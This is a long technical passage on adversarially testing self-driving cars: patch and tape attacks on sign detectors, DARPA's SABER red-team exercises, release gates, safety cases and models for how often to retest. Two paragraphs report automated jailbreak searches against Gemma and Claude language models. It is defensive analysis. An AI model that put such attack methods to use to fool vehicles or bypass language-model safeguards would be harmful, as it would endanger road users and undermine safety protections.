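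During training, the testers' main job is to withhold some attacks from the engineers. If they have 20 patches, they might give the engineers 12 to train the detector on and never show them the other eight. A detector that resists only the 12 has learnt to handle those particular patches, but not new ones.

The automated test of each new detector should replay stored patches, which takes minutes, and optimise fresh ones against the new weights, which takes hours. If the stored patches succeed in 25% of frames, down from 40%, but fresh ones succeed in 65%, up from 60%, the new detector is no more robust than the old one and may be slightly worse. Model-level success rates aren't enough to approve a release, but a sudden rise is a good reason to send the detector back.

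At integration, engineers usually run three kinds of closed-loop test. In software-in-the-loop testing, the car's software runs on ordinary computers and drives a simulated car. Hardware-in-the-loop testing uses the car's real computer, and sometimes its real camera and brake unit, while a simulator generates the road. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car responds to a partly simulated scene.

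Running the system on the car's own computer can change a test's result through timing alone, an effect that a simulation on a fast workstation would miss. If a filter for suspicious patches needs 100 milliseconds per frame on that computer, the system can process only 10 of the camera's 30 frames a second. At 30 mph, the car then travels 1.3 m between processed frames instead of 0.45 m. A tracker that needs six detections in a row to add a sign takes 0.6 seconds instead of 0.2.

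Tests of attacks that use pulsed lamps or lens stickers also need the real camera. Engineers can point it at a screen, though a screen is much dimmer than a sunny street and adds its own flicker.

Liu and colleagues' MetAdv platform covers all three kinds of test. It starts with a harmless traffic scene in the CARLA simulator. A language model picks a road user whose behaviour could endanger the car, and the platform adds other vehicles on risky paths to make a collision more likely. The tester can then add a physical attack or one of 23 digital ones. For physical attacks, a separate program draws the camouflaged object so that gradients can be calculated, and CARLA draws the rest of the scene.

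In MetAdv's hardware test, a person sits in a driving simulator's cockpit and can interrupt the system. In the vehicle test, a driver sits in a real car and the platform records every takeover. It can also record the driver's eye movements and brain activity. Liu and colleagues suggest comparing takeover rates to judge how robust a system is. But a nervous driver takes over sooner than a trusting one, so the same drivers would have to test each version.

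A shared platform such as MetAdv saves engineers from rebuilding each attack for each kind of test. But the three-page description of MetAdv contains no test results. It also describes the physical attacks as camouflage on objects, so a carmaker would need other equipment to test attacks that use lamps, lasers or tape.

On the track, the red team attacks the version the company intends to ship. At three minutes per run, a crew might manage 100 runs in a day, allowing for set-up. The team should spend some on the planned attacks and some on whatever it thinks of after watching the car. It also needs runs with a clean sign and at least one night session.

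After release, a car has no record of the signs it has missed, but the operator can compare its detections with a map or with those of other cars. Suppose 1,000 cars each pass 50 stop signs a day, and the comparison flags 0.1% of these 50,000 approaches. One person can review the resulting 50 alerts in under two hours, at two minutes each. At 2%, there would be 1,000 alerts a day, too many to review properly. Clusters deserve attention first, because five misses at the same sign in one afternoon are more suspicious than five across a city.

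Outsiders also find weaknesses, as Wang and colleagues did with their rented cars. The manufacturer needs to publish an address for such reports, give someone the authority to act on them, and promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules. A credible report should also trigger a new test.

### DARPA's field exercises

DARPA's SABER programme is a useful model for the red-team days because DARPA has published its plan in some detail. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, argues in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testing has been "overly focused on the model". An enemy could also attack the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the process that produces the model.

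SABER consists of two nine-month exercises. In one, an autonomous ground vehicle drives across terrain to a goal, and the red team tries to reduce its average speed. In the other, drones fly reconnaissance or strike missions, and the red team tries to make them fail. The programme takes 24 months, including four months of preparation and two months for writing up.

Each exercise has experiments in months 1, 3, 6 and 9. The month 1 experiment uses only existing tools, to set a baseline. Later experiments add tools that contractors have developed for the programme. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), each experiment will last at least seven days. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes the exercises as more than one-off checks.

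Contractors develop attacks and combine them into a toolkit, other research teams provide the vehicles, and a government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and assesses the damage. The contractors and the government team form the red team, which can use printed objects, break into computers, interfere with sensors by radio, or combine these methods. For example, it could steal the model's weights and use them to design an adversarial patch. It could also corrupt the data on which the vehicle's developers retrain the model. It is not allowed to take over the steering directly, because the attack has to work through the AI.

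According to DARPA's call for proposals, the red team gets no passwords, model weights or hidden access in advance. But according to the FAQ, experiments will include white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box access. Gray-box usually means partial knowledge of the system, and hidden-box presumably means the attacker can't even query the model. The red team may therefore have to gain access by itself in some runs and be given it in others.

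Carmakers should vary testers' access in the same way, because comparing the results shows how much protection secrecy provides. If an attack makes the car miss the stop line in 60% of runs when the testers have the weights and in 5% when they don't, the car's safety depends heavily on nobody stealing the weights.

DARPA says the red team will share its findings with the vehicles' developers, but that making the vehicles more robust is outside the programme's scope. Separating testing from repair helps because testers who design a defence have a reason to go easy on it later. However, a weakness can remain unfixed after the exercise unless somebody else has the money and the duty to fix it, so a carmaker should name that person before track testing begins.

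### Remaining performance, time and cost

DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness with a single score:

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

$P$ is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, so 0.6 means it keeps 60% of its speed. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of creating and delivering the attack, scaled so that the maximum is 1. DARPA will decide how to scale them after the baseline experiments. The weights $\theta$ set how much each quantity counts and, according to DARPA's presentation to bidders, sum to 1. A higher score means a more effective red team.

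Suppose the vehicle averages 20 km/h when nobody attacks it, and the maximum time and cost are 10 days and $50,000. Patches along the route take two days and $5,000, and slow the vehicle to 12 km/h. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the score is

$$R = \frac{1}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.1} = \frac{1}{0.38} \approx 2.63$$

A laser that stops the vehicle completely but takes eight days and $40,000 scores slightly less. The ranking reverses if performance counts for more.

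| Attack (invented figures) | $P$ | $T$ | $C$ | Score with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Score with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that slow the vehicle | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Laser that stops the vehicle | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.50 | 6.25 |
| No attack | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.25 |

The last row shows that a red team can do nothing and still score 2.00, so a score means little without this comparison. The presentation also calls $1/R$ a proxy for operational security risk. This is confusing because $1/R$ falls as attacks get better, so a low value indicates a high risk.

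DARPA wants the score to exceed the month 1 baseline by 10% in month 3, 20% in month 6 and 40% in month 9. If the patches above were the baseline, the red team would have to reach a score of 3.68 by month 9. To do that with the same time and cost, it would have to slow the vehicle to 7.7 km/h. Making the same patches faster and cheaper would not be enough, because patches that leave the vehicle at 60% of its speed would score only 3.33 even if they were free and instant.

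These targets measure the red team's progress only if the vehicle stays much the same. A carmaker changes its car and wants to know whether the car has improved, so it should keep the attacks constant for that comparison. It should also report performance, time and cost separately, so that a cheap attack that causes a nuisance doesn't rank above a more expensive one that causes a crash.

No results from SABER appear to be public yet, and the contracts are recent. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract and Lockheed Martin a $4.7 million contract in February 2026. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the schedule began in February, the ground exercise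 would last until about February 2027 and the drone exercise until about November 2027. Contractors need DARPA's approval to publish, so the public may never see detailed results.

The three contracts total $12.6 million for eight experiments, or about $1.6 million per experiment. Much of that pays for developing new tools, and the total excludes the cost of the government team and the vehicles. A carmaker using existing attacks and its own cars could run a week of track tests for far less.

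### What practitioners say they do

Many people who test self-driving systems have never done adversarial testing. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, 54 of 100 participants had done it, and 27 had tested sensors. Of those 27, apparently 23 protect the sensors by comparing several and looking for anomalies, while five use physical protection such as shields. The survey doesn't separate digital attacks from physical ones, so the share who have tested a physical attack, such as a printed patch, could be much lower than 54%.

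Of the 80 participants who work on systems with separate modules, 39 test only the modules, so their tests can't show whether a missed frame leads to a missed stop. None of the 20 who work on end-to-end systems reported white-box testing, which Liao and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of inspecting such a system's inner workings. But a developer doesn't need to understand a network to calculate its gradients, so if these teams have the weights, they are passing up a powerful test.

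A reported 52.73% of practitioners favoured real roads, while 62.30% of researchers favoured simulators. Neither figure gives a whole number of people if 59 participants worked at research institutes and 41 elsewhere, so the percentages may have a different base.

Liao and colleagues sent 5,200 emails and received 206 replies, of which they kept 90. They added ten people from their own networks who had tried out the questionnaire. The response rate was 4%, so people who care about testing are probably overrepresented. Liao and colleagues also talked to four professionals for a total of six hours before the survey and asked 27 participants open questions afterwards. In these conversations, researchers tended to see end-to-end systems as simpler, while people who deploy them said they can be harder to validate and debug, which is relevant to planning.

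### Testers inside and outside the company

A carmaker's own testers have the model's weights, know every defence and can attack a new detector as soon as it finishes training. But they work for the people who want to ship it, and they share the designers' assumptions. Tramèr, Carlini and their colleagues broke 13 defences whose designers had already tested them, which suggests that good intentions and full access are not enough.

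Outside testers bring new ideas and don't have a launch date to meet, but they need weeks to learn the system, and without the weights they can only imitate a weaker attacker. A laboratory that hopes for another contract may avoid embarrassing its client. Independence therefore depends on who chooses the attacks, who pays and who can see the report. SABER handles this well in one respect, because the people who attack the vehicles score higher when their attacks work.

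*AI Integrity* (2026) argues for government-led red teams. It deals with secret tampering with leading AI companies' models rather than physical attacks, but it cites a relevant precedent. In the 1997 exercise Eligible Receiver, a US National Security Agency team used only public tools and off-the-shelf equipment to simulate attacks on infrastructure and military networks. Existing defences proved inadequate even against these fairly simple attacks. A government can also pay for tests that would embarrass a company, although it may then keep the results secret.

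Finding the right people is difficult for any organisation. According to *AI Integrity*, traditional red teams know how to break into networks but usually don't know how to attack machine learning, while machine learning specialists may lack the practical skills of a state's agents. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, also call for teams with several kinds of expertise. They propose red teaming at two levels, the individual model and the whole system throughout its development. For a car, the team would need at least someone who can optimise a patch, someone who understands cameras and lasers, and someone who is good at thinking up attacks.

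Competitions are another way to bring in outsiders. NIST considers contests between human red-teamers a better way to measure how defences hold up against real adversaries, who keep adapting their attacks. A carmaker could lend a car and a track to several teams for a week and pay for each new weakness. Competitors choose targets they expect to beat, though, so if nobody attacks a sensor, it may be very secure or the teams may just have preferred other targets.

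It is probably best to divide the testing between internal and outside teams. Internal testers should run the automated attacks and simulations, which are too frequent for an outside team to handle. The outside team should control the track tests, have access to the model's weights under a confidentiality agreement, and report directly to the person who decides on the release.

### The release gate

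A release gate is a set of test criteria that a version must meet before it ships. A usable gate sets a limit for each group of attacks and the number of runs needed to show that the car is below it. Requiring only that the red team has tested the car is not enough, because the car would pass whatever the team found. The limits below are only examples, and they apply to the 95% upper bound on how often an attack makes the car cross the stop line.

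| Attacks within the means of | Highest acceptable upper bound | Runs needed if no attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A prankster | 1% | 299 per attack |
| A criminal | 10% | 29 per attack |
| Only a state | No fixed limit, but a written decision | Depends on the attack |

The limit is strictest for the prankster because cheap attacks are likely to be the most common. Showing that a car meets this limit also takes the most testing, about three days on the track for each attack. Simulation can replace some of the track runs if the carmaker has calibrated it for that attack.

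The release gate also has to count every run. An attack that succeeds 10% of the time has a 4% chance of failing 30 times in a row. If a project manager can repeat that 30-run series ten times and keep the best result, the chance of getting a series with no successful attacks rises to about 35%. A version that fails should be retested only after a documented change.

The person who decides whether a release goes ahead should not be responsible for meeting the launch date. Exceptions to the release criteria will happen anyway, so the company should require a signature and a reason for each one. If every release needs an exception, either the criteria are too strict or the company isn't enforcing them.

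### After a successful attack

In the hypothetical example, an adversarial patch made version 4.2 of the software run the stop sign in 4 of 30 track tests at dusk in rain. The carmaker has four options.

It can repair the detector, for example by retraining it or adding a filter. This deals with the cause but may take months. The testers then have to optimise a new patch against the repaired detector.

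Restricting the operating conditions is faster. The carmaker could switch off self-driving at dusk in rain, provided the car can recognise those conditions and stop safely or hand over to a driver. The testers then have to try the patch just outside the restriction, in dry weather at dusk and in rain by day. A lower speed limit is a milder restriction. Gentle braking takes 12 m from 20 mph instead of 26 m from 30 mph, which gives the detector another 14 m to find the sign. This doesn't help if the patch works all the way to the line.

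Adding another sensor or source of information can also help. A patch that fools a colour camera may not fool an infrared one, and a stored map of stop signs is immune to patches. But the map won't include a temporary sign that a road crew put up this morning. New sensors are also expensive to fit to cars that customers already own, and each one requires more testing.

Finally, the carmaker can accept the weakness and give its reasons. This is defensible if the attack takes great effort, does limited harm or is easy to notice. The acceptance should have an expiry date, because the reasons may stop being true.

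The safety case records the choice. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* makes the important point that a case built on tests in normal conditions stops holding once an adversary is present. The reason is easy to see if $q$ is the share of approaches at which somebody has attacked the sign:

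$$m = (1-q)\,m_0 + q\,m_a$$

$m$ is the overall rate of missed stops, $m_0$ the rate at ordinary signs and $m_a$ the rate under attack. Suppose millions of miles of driving show that the car misses one ordinary sign in 100,000. If $m_a$ is 13%, attacks cause as many missed stops as ordinary errors once attackers target about one in 13,000 approaches to a stop sign. That driving provides good evidence about $m_0$ but almost none about $m_a$, and past attacks are a poor guide to future $q$.

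An entry for the invented patch might look like this:

| Part of the safety case | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car stops at stop signs despite attacks within the means of a prankster or a criminal |
| Evidence against it | 4 violations in 30 track runs at dusk in rain; upper bound 28% |
| Decision | Switch off self-driving at dusk in rain until version 4.3 |
| Evidence for the decision | New patches, 30 runs at dusk in dry weather and 30 in rain by day: no violations; upper bound 9.5% for each |
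| Assumptions | The car recognises dusk and rain reliably; the weights remain secret |
| Person responsible | Head of safety |
| Reopen if | The weights leak, somebody publishes a similar patch, or the operating conditions change |

Assumptions such as "the weights remain secret" are easy to write down but hard to check. Someone in the company has to be responsible for telling the head of safety when one fails.

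### Attacks that seem too laborious to matter

A launch manager may object that the testers had the weights and spent months optimising the patch, and that no real attacker will go to such trouble to make a car run a stop sign. If $q$ is practically zero, so is the expected harm, and the attack shouldn't block the release. And if the new version is better at detecting pedestrians, each month of delay leaves people exposed to the old one.

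This is a serious argument. A carmaker that waits until nobody could possibly attack its car will never release anything, and effort does deter most people. The trouble is that the manager has counted only the effort of the first attack. If designing an attack costs $D$ and each use costs another $r$, the average cost of $n$ uses is

$$\frac{D}{n} + r$$

Suppose the patch costs $500,000 to design and $20 to print and mount. A single attack costs $500,020, but the average falls to $70 over 10,000 attacks. The same pattern may work on every car with that version of the software, and anyone who obtains the file doesn't have to pay for the design, so a prankster could use a patch that only a state could have developed.

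The manager can reply that many attacks don't spread like this. Each attacker needs a laser, a place beside the road and practice in aiming to remove a pedestrian from a LiDAR's view. A published design saves some of the work, but every new site still needs equipment and people. For such attacks, $r$ stays high and effort does limit how often they occur.

High effort is a good reason to release a car with a known weakness only if most of the effort recurs with every use, as it does for the laser but not for the patch. Even then, it does little to protect someone a state wants to kill, because the attack only has to succeed once. An operator might therefore release the car for the general public but not let it drive a head of government.

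SABER's score combines the time and cost of creating an attack with those of delivering it. A carmaker should record the two separately and review the cost of creation more often, since one leaked file can reduce it to zero.

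## How often to test: by the calendar, after changes and after new attacks

Results from a car's track tests can become out of date because the manufacturer changes the car, the roads change or attackers learn something new. The manufacturer knows when it changes the car and can find out when somebody publishes an attack, so it can retest after either. But it may never hear that a city has fitted street lamps that flicker differently, or that a gang has built a better laser. It can only account for changes like these by retesting at fixed intervals.

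Relying on only one of these three triggers leaves large gaps. Suppose a carmaker tests every January and releases a new detector in February. If an adversarial patch makes the new detector miss a road sign that the old one recognised, customers drive with the flaw for 11 months before the next test. Testing only after new attacks are published would be no better, because a change to the detector can make an old patch work again without anyone publishing a new attack.

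A manufacturer that tests only after changes has no reason to retest an unchanged car when a new attack appears. In 2019, the security company McAfee told Tesla and the camera supplier Mobileye about an attack on two 2016 Teslas. Its researchers lengthened the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign with a two-inch strip of black tape, and the car read the sign as 85 mph. With cruise control on, the car began to accelerate until the driver braked. A 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera did not seem to be vulnerable, though McAfee tested it only briefly. According to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*, owners of the older Teslas could not upgrade to the newer hardware.

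### Which changes count

The misread sign was dangerous only because Tesla had released software that let drivers set the cruise control to the speed limit the car had read. Before that release, the error would only have put a wrong number on a display. A change to anything from the sensor to the brakes should therefore trigger a retest, not just a change to the AI model. For example, if engineers let the tracker drop a sign after 6 missed detections instead of 60, the same adversarial patch becomes far more dangerous. Allowing the car to drive in snow for the first time should also trigger a retest, even if it changes only one line in a settings file.

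Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) write in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that new model weights need validation before release. But they also describe robots that store records or skills for later use without changing their weights. Such a robot may respond differently to a sign in June than it did in May, although its version number is the same. Its maker could test it with several months of stored memories, or clear the memory regularly so that the robot stays close to the state in which it was tested. Gao and colleagues also point out that releasing new weights doesn't by itself activate them on a robot, so the maker has to keep track of which versions are running.

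### Updates that reopen old weaknesses

An update can make a model more robust on average and still expose it to attacks that the old version resisted. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, call these cases robustness negative flips. They measure them as

$$\mathrm{RNF} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y^{\,old}(x'_j)=y_j \ \text{and}\ \hat y^{\,new}(x''_j)\neq y_j\big]$$

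where $m$ is the number of test images, $y_j$ the correct label and $\hat y$ a model's answer. The attacked images $x'_j$ and $x''_j$ come from separate attacks on the old and the new model. The rate is therefore the share of images on which the attack fails against the old model and succeeds against the new one.

The researchers took seven image classifiers that other groups had trained to resist attacks and tested every possible replacement of one with another. They used 2,000 small photographs and a digital attack that changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. Even when the new model was more robust overall, the attack failed against the old model but succeeded against the new one on roughly 2% to 6% of the images.

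When one model was replaced, the attack's overall success rate fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, a difference of 18 images. The attack stopped working on 144 images but started working on 126 others, about one in nine of the images on which it had failed against the old model.

Updates that improve accuracy on ordinary images can do much more damage. Angioni and colleagues also tried a training method that discourages new mistakes on ordinary images but doesn't include attacked ones. In the most extreme case, the error rate on ordinary images fell from 15.48% to 5.35%, while the attack's success rate rose from 44.05% to 84.05%. A carmaker that ran only its normal tests would have seen only the improvement. Their own method also trains on attacked images, but on average it lowered the rate of negative flips by only 0.18 percentage points compared with simply swapping the models, so retesting is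 still necessary.

These were digital attacks on photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, and replacing a whole model is a bigger change than most updates. The best evidence on incremental updates comes from malware detection. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) updated detectors step by step with new samples. After an update, up to 3% to 6% of the malware that a detector had previously caught could evade it. Changing the training method cut this share by as much as half.

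Attackers could exploit this. *MADAR* (2025) describes a "retrograde malware attack", in which attackers bring back old malware after the defender has updated its detector using only new samples. *MalCL* (2025) adds that old malware is more likely to get through the longer it has been since the original training. A carmaker should therefore keep old adversarial patches in its attack suite even after they stop working, since storing them costs almost nothing.

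The suite also has to be large enough to reveal such flips. If an update makes 6% of blocked attacks work again, independently of each other, a suite of 20 stored patches has a 71% chance of containing at least one. At 2%, the chance is 33%, and the carmaker would need about 150 patches to raise it to 95%. The carmaker should compare the results patch by patch, because the average success rate can fall while individual patches start to work again. Since results also vary by chance, testers should run the old version twice to see how many flips appear without an update.

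Replaying old attacks isn't enough, however. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) used an automated search to find prompts that make Google's Gemma language models give harmful answers. New prompts succeeded 21.3% of the time against Gemma 1, 19.0% against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. But prompts developed against the other versions succeeded only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time against Gemma 3, so a tester who only replayed old prompts would have underestimated how vulnerable that version was.

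Mitra repeated each search only three times and treats the pattern as tentative. The models also differ in size, and Gemma 3 was the first that could process images, which might explain the setback. An earlier version of the paper counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, which made the replayed attacks look 6 to 16 times as effective. Results from two model versions are comparable only if the definition of success stays the same.

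A minor update can change robustness substantially. According to *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), robustness improved markedly from Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, and most of the gain disappeared with the next point release. These results come from chatbots rather than physical-world systems such as stop-sign detectors, but they are a good reason to test minor updates too.

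### How long an attack keeps working

A patch designed for one version of a detector may also work on the next. There is little direct evidence on this from successive versions of a commercial car, so the best substitute is evidence from the YOLO family of detectors. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) reports that patches designed for YOLO v2 succeeded 10.5% to 13.8% of the time against YOLO v3, but worked much better from certain angles. They didn't work against two detectors with a different architecture. A carmaker's routine update probably changes less than the step from YOLO v2 to v3, so more patches may still work after it.

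Patches can transfer much better from newer models to older ones than the other way round. In *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of pedestrian detection by roadside cameras, a patch designed for YOLO v5 succeeded 87.05% of the time against the older YOLO v2. Patches designed on YOLO models succeeded only 3.81% to 29.90% of the time against Faster R-CNN, which works differently. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024) compares 280 patches on 28 detectors. The newer YOLO v9 and v10 resisted the patches best, but the larger versions of both also produced the patches that transferred best.

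As better detectors become public, attackers can use them as surrogates to design attacks on older cars, while a car that can't be updated stays as vulnerable as it was. A manufacturer should therefore keep testing each old version for as long as many customers still use it.

A type of weakness can also outlast any particular adversarial patch. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) describes road patches that attacked the lane-centring system in OpenPilot 0.7.0. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) tests a later version, which keeps a larger distance from the car in front than an earlier version did but brakes aggressively when approaching it. Every simulation with attacks on its perception and no extra safety measures still ended in an accident. One driving scenario also ended in a collision without any attack, so not every accident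 can be blamed on the attacks. The attacks also differed from those in the 2020 paper, so the results don't show that the 2020 patches would still work.

An attacker who steals a model's weights has everything needed to attack that version. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024) proposes replacing a leaked model with a new version and measuring how well attacks designed on the leaked one transfer to it. A carmaker could test its update this way before telling customers that the problem is fixed.

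### Intervals in payments and finance

Companies that handle payment cards already test both on a schedule and after changes. Version 4.0.1 of the card industry's security standard requires penetration tests from inside and outside the network at least every 12 months and after any significant upgrade or change. WithPCI reproduces the two rules in *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed* and *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed*. The rules' stated aim is to test "as frequently as needed to address evolving and new attacks and threats", but neither rule lists a new attack as a trigger.

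The standard requires some other tests more often. Companies must scan for known vulnerabilities at least every three months, according to Tenable's *PCI DSS v4.0 Overview*. Service providers must also test the barriers between card data and the rest of their network every six months, and after any change to how those barriers work, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* (2025).

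The EU requires important financial firms to undergo more elaborate but less frequent tests. In these threat-led penetration tests, a red team uses information about real attackers to imitate them. *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), an article of the EU's financial resilience law, DORA, requires a test at least every three years, though the authority can lengthen or shorten the interval for a particular firm. The FMA's *DORA*, guidance from Austria's financial regulator, also lists testing at least once a year for critical systems, and after larger changes or incidents.

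The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) says that gathering intelligence for these exercises typically takes about four weeks and that the red team should have at least 12 weeks for the attack itself. The red team attacks live systems, and most of the firm's staff don't know about the exercise, because knowing would make them more alert than usual.

Carmakers can copy the structure of these rules: frequent cheap tests, rarer expensive ones, extra tests after changes and a deadline that nobody can keep postponing. They have less reason to copy the numbers. A payment company can usually tell a significant change to its network from a trivial one, but no engineer can judge the effect of retraining a detector on a few thousand new pictures by reading its weights. A bank can also let a red team attack its live systems, but a carmaker can't test its customers'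 cars by making them miss stop signs on the road. Secrecy matters less too, because a detector performs the same whether or not a test is expected, so only tests of the people who monitor the cars need to be secret.

Security firms don't agree on how often to test. *Penetration Testing and Legacy Systems* (2024) cites one firm's view that there is no "magic formula" and another's advice to test at least once a year and again after applying security patches. Testing after a patch is easy to forget with cars, but retraining a car's detector to fix one weakness can create another.

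### A model for choosing the interval

A simple model can at least show what the interval depends on. Suppose new flaws appear at a steady rate of $\lambda$ a year, and each causes losses of $L$ a year until a test finds it. A test costs $c$, finds every flaw and takes place every $T$ years. A flaw is equally likely to appear at any time between two tests, so it remains undetected for $T/2$ years on average. The yearly cost of tests and flaws together is

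$$K(T) = \frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda L T}{2}$$

Testing more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest where the derivative $-c/T^2 + \lambda L/2$ is zero, which gives

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda L}}$$

With the illustrative figures $c$ = \$200,000, $\lambda$ = 2 and $L$ = \$1 million, the best interval between tests is $\sqrt{0.2}$ years, or about 5.4 months.

No real test finds every flaw. Suppose each test finds a given flaw with probability $p$, independently of earlier tests. It then takes $1/p$ tests on average to find the flaw. The first comes after $T/2$ years on average and each further one after another $T$, so the average delay is $T(1/p - 1/2)$. The best interval becomes

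$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{c}{\lambda L\,(1/p - 1/2)}}$$

If a test finds a flaw only half the time, the interval falls to about 3.1 months. The table shows the yearly cost with the same figures.

| Interval | Cost if tests find every flaw | Cost if tests find half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $2.5 million | $2.7 million |
| 3 months | $1.1 million | $1.6 million |
| 6 months | $0.9 million | $1.9 million |
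| 1 year | $1.2 million | $3.2 million |
| 3 years | $3.1 million | $9.1 million |

Better tests can save more money than extra tests. Raising the detection rate from 50% to 90% lengthens the best interval between tests from 3.1 to 4.9 months and lowers the yearly cost by about $560,000. The carmaker could spend up to that amount each year on more skilled testers without increasing its total cost.

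### Repeating the same tests and guessing the losses

A fixed attack suite usually misses the same flaws each time it is run. For example, a suite without a pulsed lamp will miss a weakness to pulsed light however often the carmaker runs it. The formula for imperfect tests assumes that the next test may find a flaw the last one missed, which is usually wrong for a fixed suite.

Suppose the suite always finds half of the flaws and never finds the rest. More frequent tests then help only with the half it can find, for which $\lambda$ is 1 and the best interval is 7.6 months. Applied to all the flaws, the formula would give 3.1 months, because the detection rate is still 50%. The flaws that the suite can't find accumulate at one a year, and after three years they cause losses of $3 million a year. The carmaker should run this suite less often and spend the savings on new attacks.

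The other problem is that nobody knows $L$. Physical attacks on cars may never have caused a recorded crash, but the next one could kill someone. With the other figures unchanged, the best interval is 17 months if $L$ is $100,000 and 1.7 months if it is $10 million.

The square root softens this problem, though. If the carmaker tests at $k$ times the best interval, the total cost rises by a factor of

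$$\frac{1}{2}\left(k + \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

Testing twice or half as often as the best schedule therefore costs only 25% more. The carmaker would have to misjudge $L$ by a factor of four to make an error that large. It can't use the formula to choose between testing every five months and every six, but it can use it to rule out testing every three years when a system has frequent flaws and large losses.

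It also leaves out repair time. If the carmaker needs three months to fix each flaw after finding it, the illustrative flaws cost another $500,000 a year. This amount doesn't depend on $T$, so the best interval stays the same, but faster repairs may be a better investment than more tests. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) similarly argues that when a deployed model is vulnerable to a newly published attack, its owner has to update it quickly, to limit the time attackers have to exploit the weakness, without losing resistance to older attacks.

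The least realistic assumption is that new flaws appear at a steady rate. Many arrive with an update or become exploitable when someone publishes an attack, and the carmaker can test for those immediately. Suppose these immediate tests deal with 1.5 of the two flaws a year, leaving 0.5 for regular tests to find. The best interval between regular tests then lengthens from 5.4 to 10.7 months if they find every flaw, or from 3.1 to 6.2 months if they find half.

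### Models with changing threats and calculating attackers

Published models of security spending drop some of these assumptions, but they deal with how much to invest, not when to test next. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) allows attacks to come in clusters and lets the defender adjust spending over time. In this model, investment is worth more when attacks are likely, and the best rate of spending falls as security improves. This is an argument against a completely fixed schedule. For example, if several people report attacks on parked cars in one month, the carmaker shouldn't wait for a red-team exercise planned for autumn.

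In the model's standard settings, further investment also becomes less worthwhile towards the end of the planning period. A carmaker that ends this period when it stops selling a car could therefore cut investment too early, because customers may drive the last cars sold for another 15 years.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models an attacker who responds to the defence. The defender first decides how much to spend on finding and repairing weaknesses faster, and the attacker then decides whether attacking is worthwhile. With no extra spending, the expected compromise time is 0.5 time units per opportunity to attack. In one example, spending on both discovery and repair reduces it to 0.204, but attacking is still worthwhile. If either discovery or repair is cheap enough, the defender does best to spend until attacking is no longer worthwhile, which reduces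 the compromise time to zero.

The interval formula ignores this deterrent effect, so it may undervalue testing. The effect should be strongest for criminals who want money. It is much weaker for a prankster who wants a video, or a state that has already decided to kill someone.

### A schedule with four kinds of test

The schedule below combines all three triggers. The costs are illustrative, for a carmaker with one car model and about 250 software builds (new versions that engineers assemble for testing) a year.

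| Test | When it is due | What the testers do | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated attacks | Every build | Replay the stored attacks, optimise new patches and compare the results with the previous build | $25,000 (250 builds at $100) |
| Track tests | Every major change, before release | Drive past clean signs, planned attacks and the worst combinations from simulation | $100,000 (four changes, five days each at $5,000 a day) |
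| Red team | At most 12 months after the last exercise | Invent new attacks and adapt known ones to the current defences | $200,000 |
| Attack review | Whenever someone publishes or reports a relevant attack | Decide within two weeks whether to test it, and finish any track test within 90 days | $60,000 (30 reviews at $1,000 and three track tests of two days) |

The total is $385,000 a year, slightly more than half of it for the red team. DARPA's SABER programme runs experiments every two or three months to develop better attacks, so its timetable is not a model for routine retesting.

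The carmaker has to define what counts as a major change before it comes under deadline pressure. New sensors, a new detector architecture, new operating conditions and any change to how the car brakes should always count as major. Retraining the same detector can count as minor if the detector does no worse against the automated attacks. If a stored patch starts working again, or new patches succeed clearly more often than before, the build needs track tests even if the engineers classed the change as minor.

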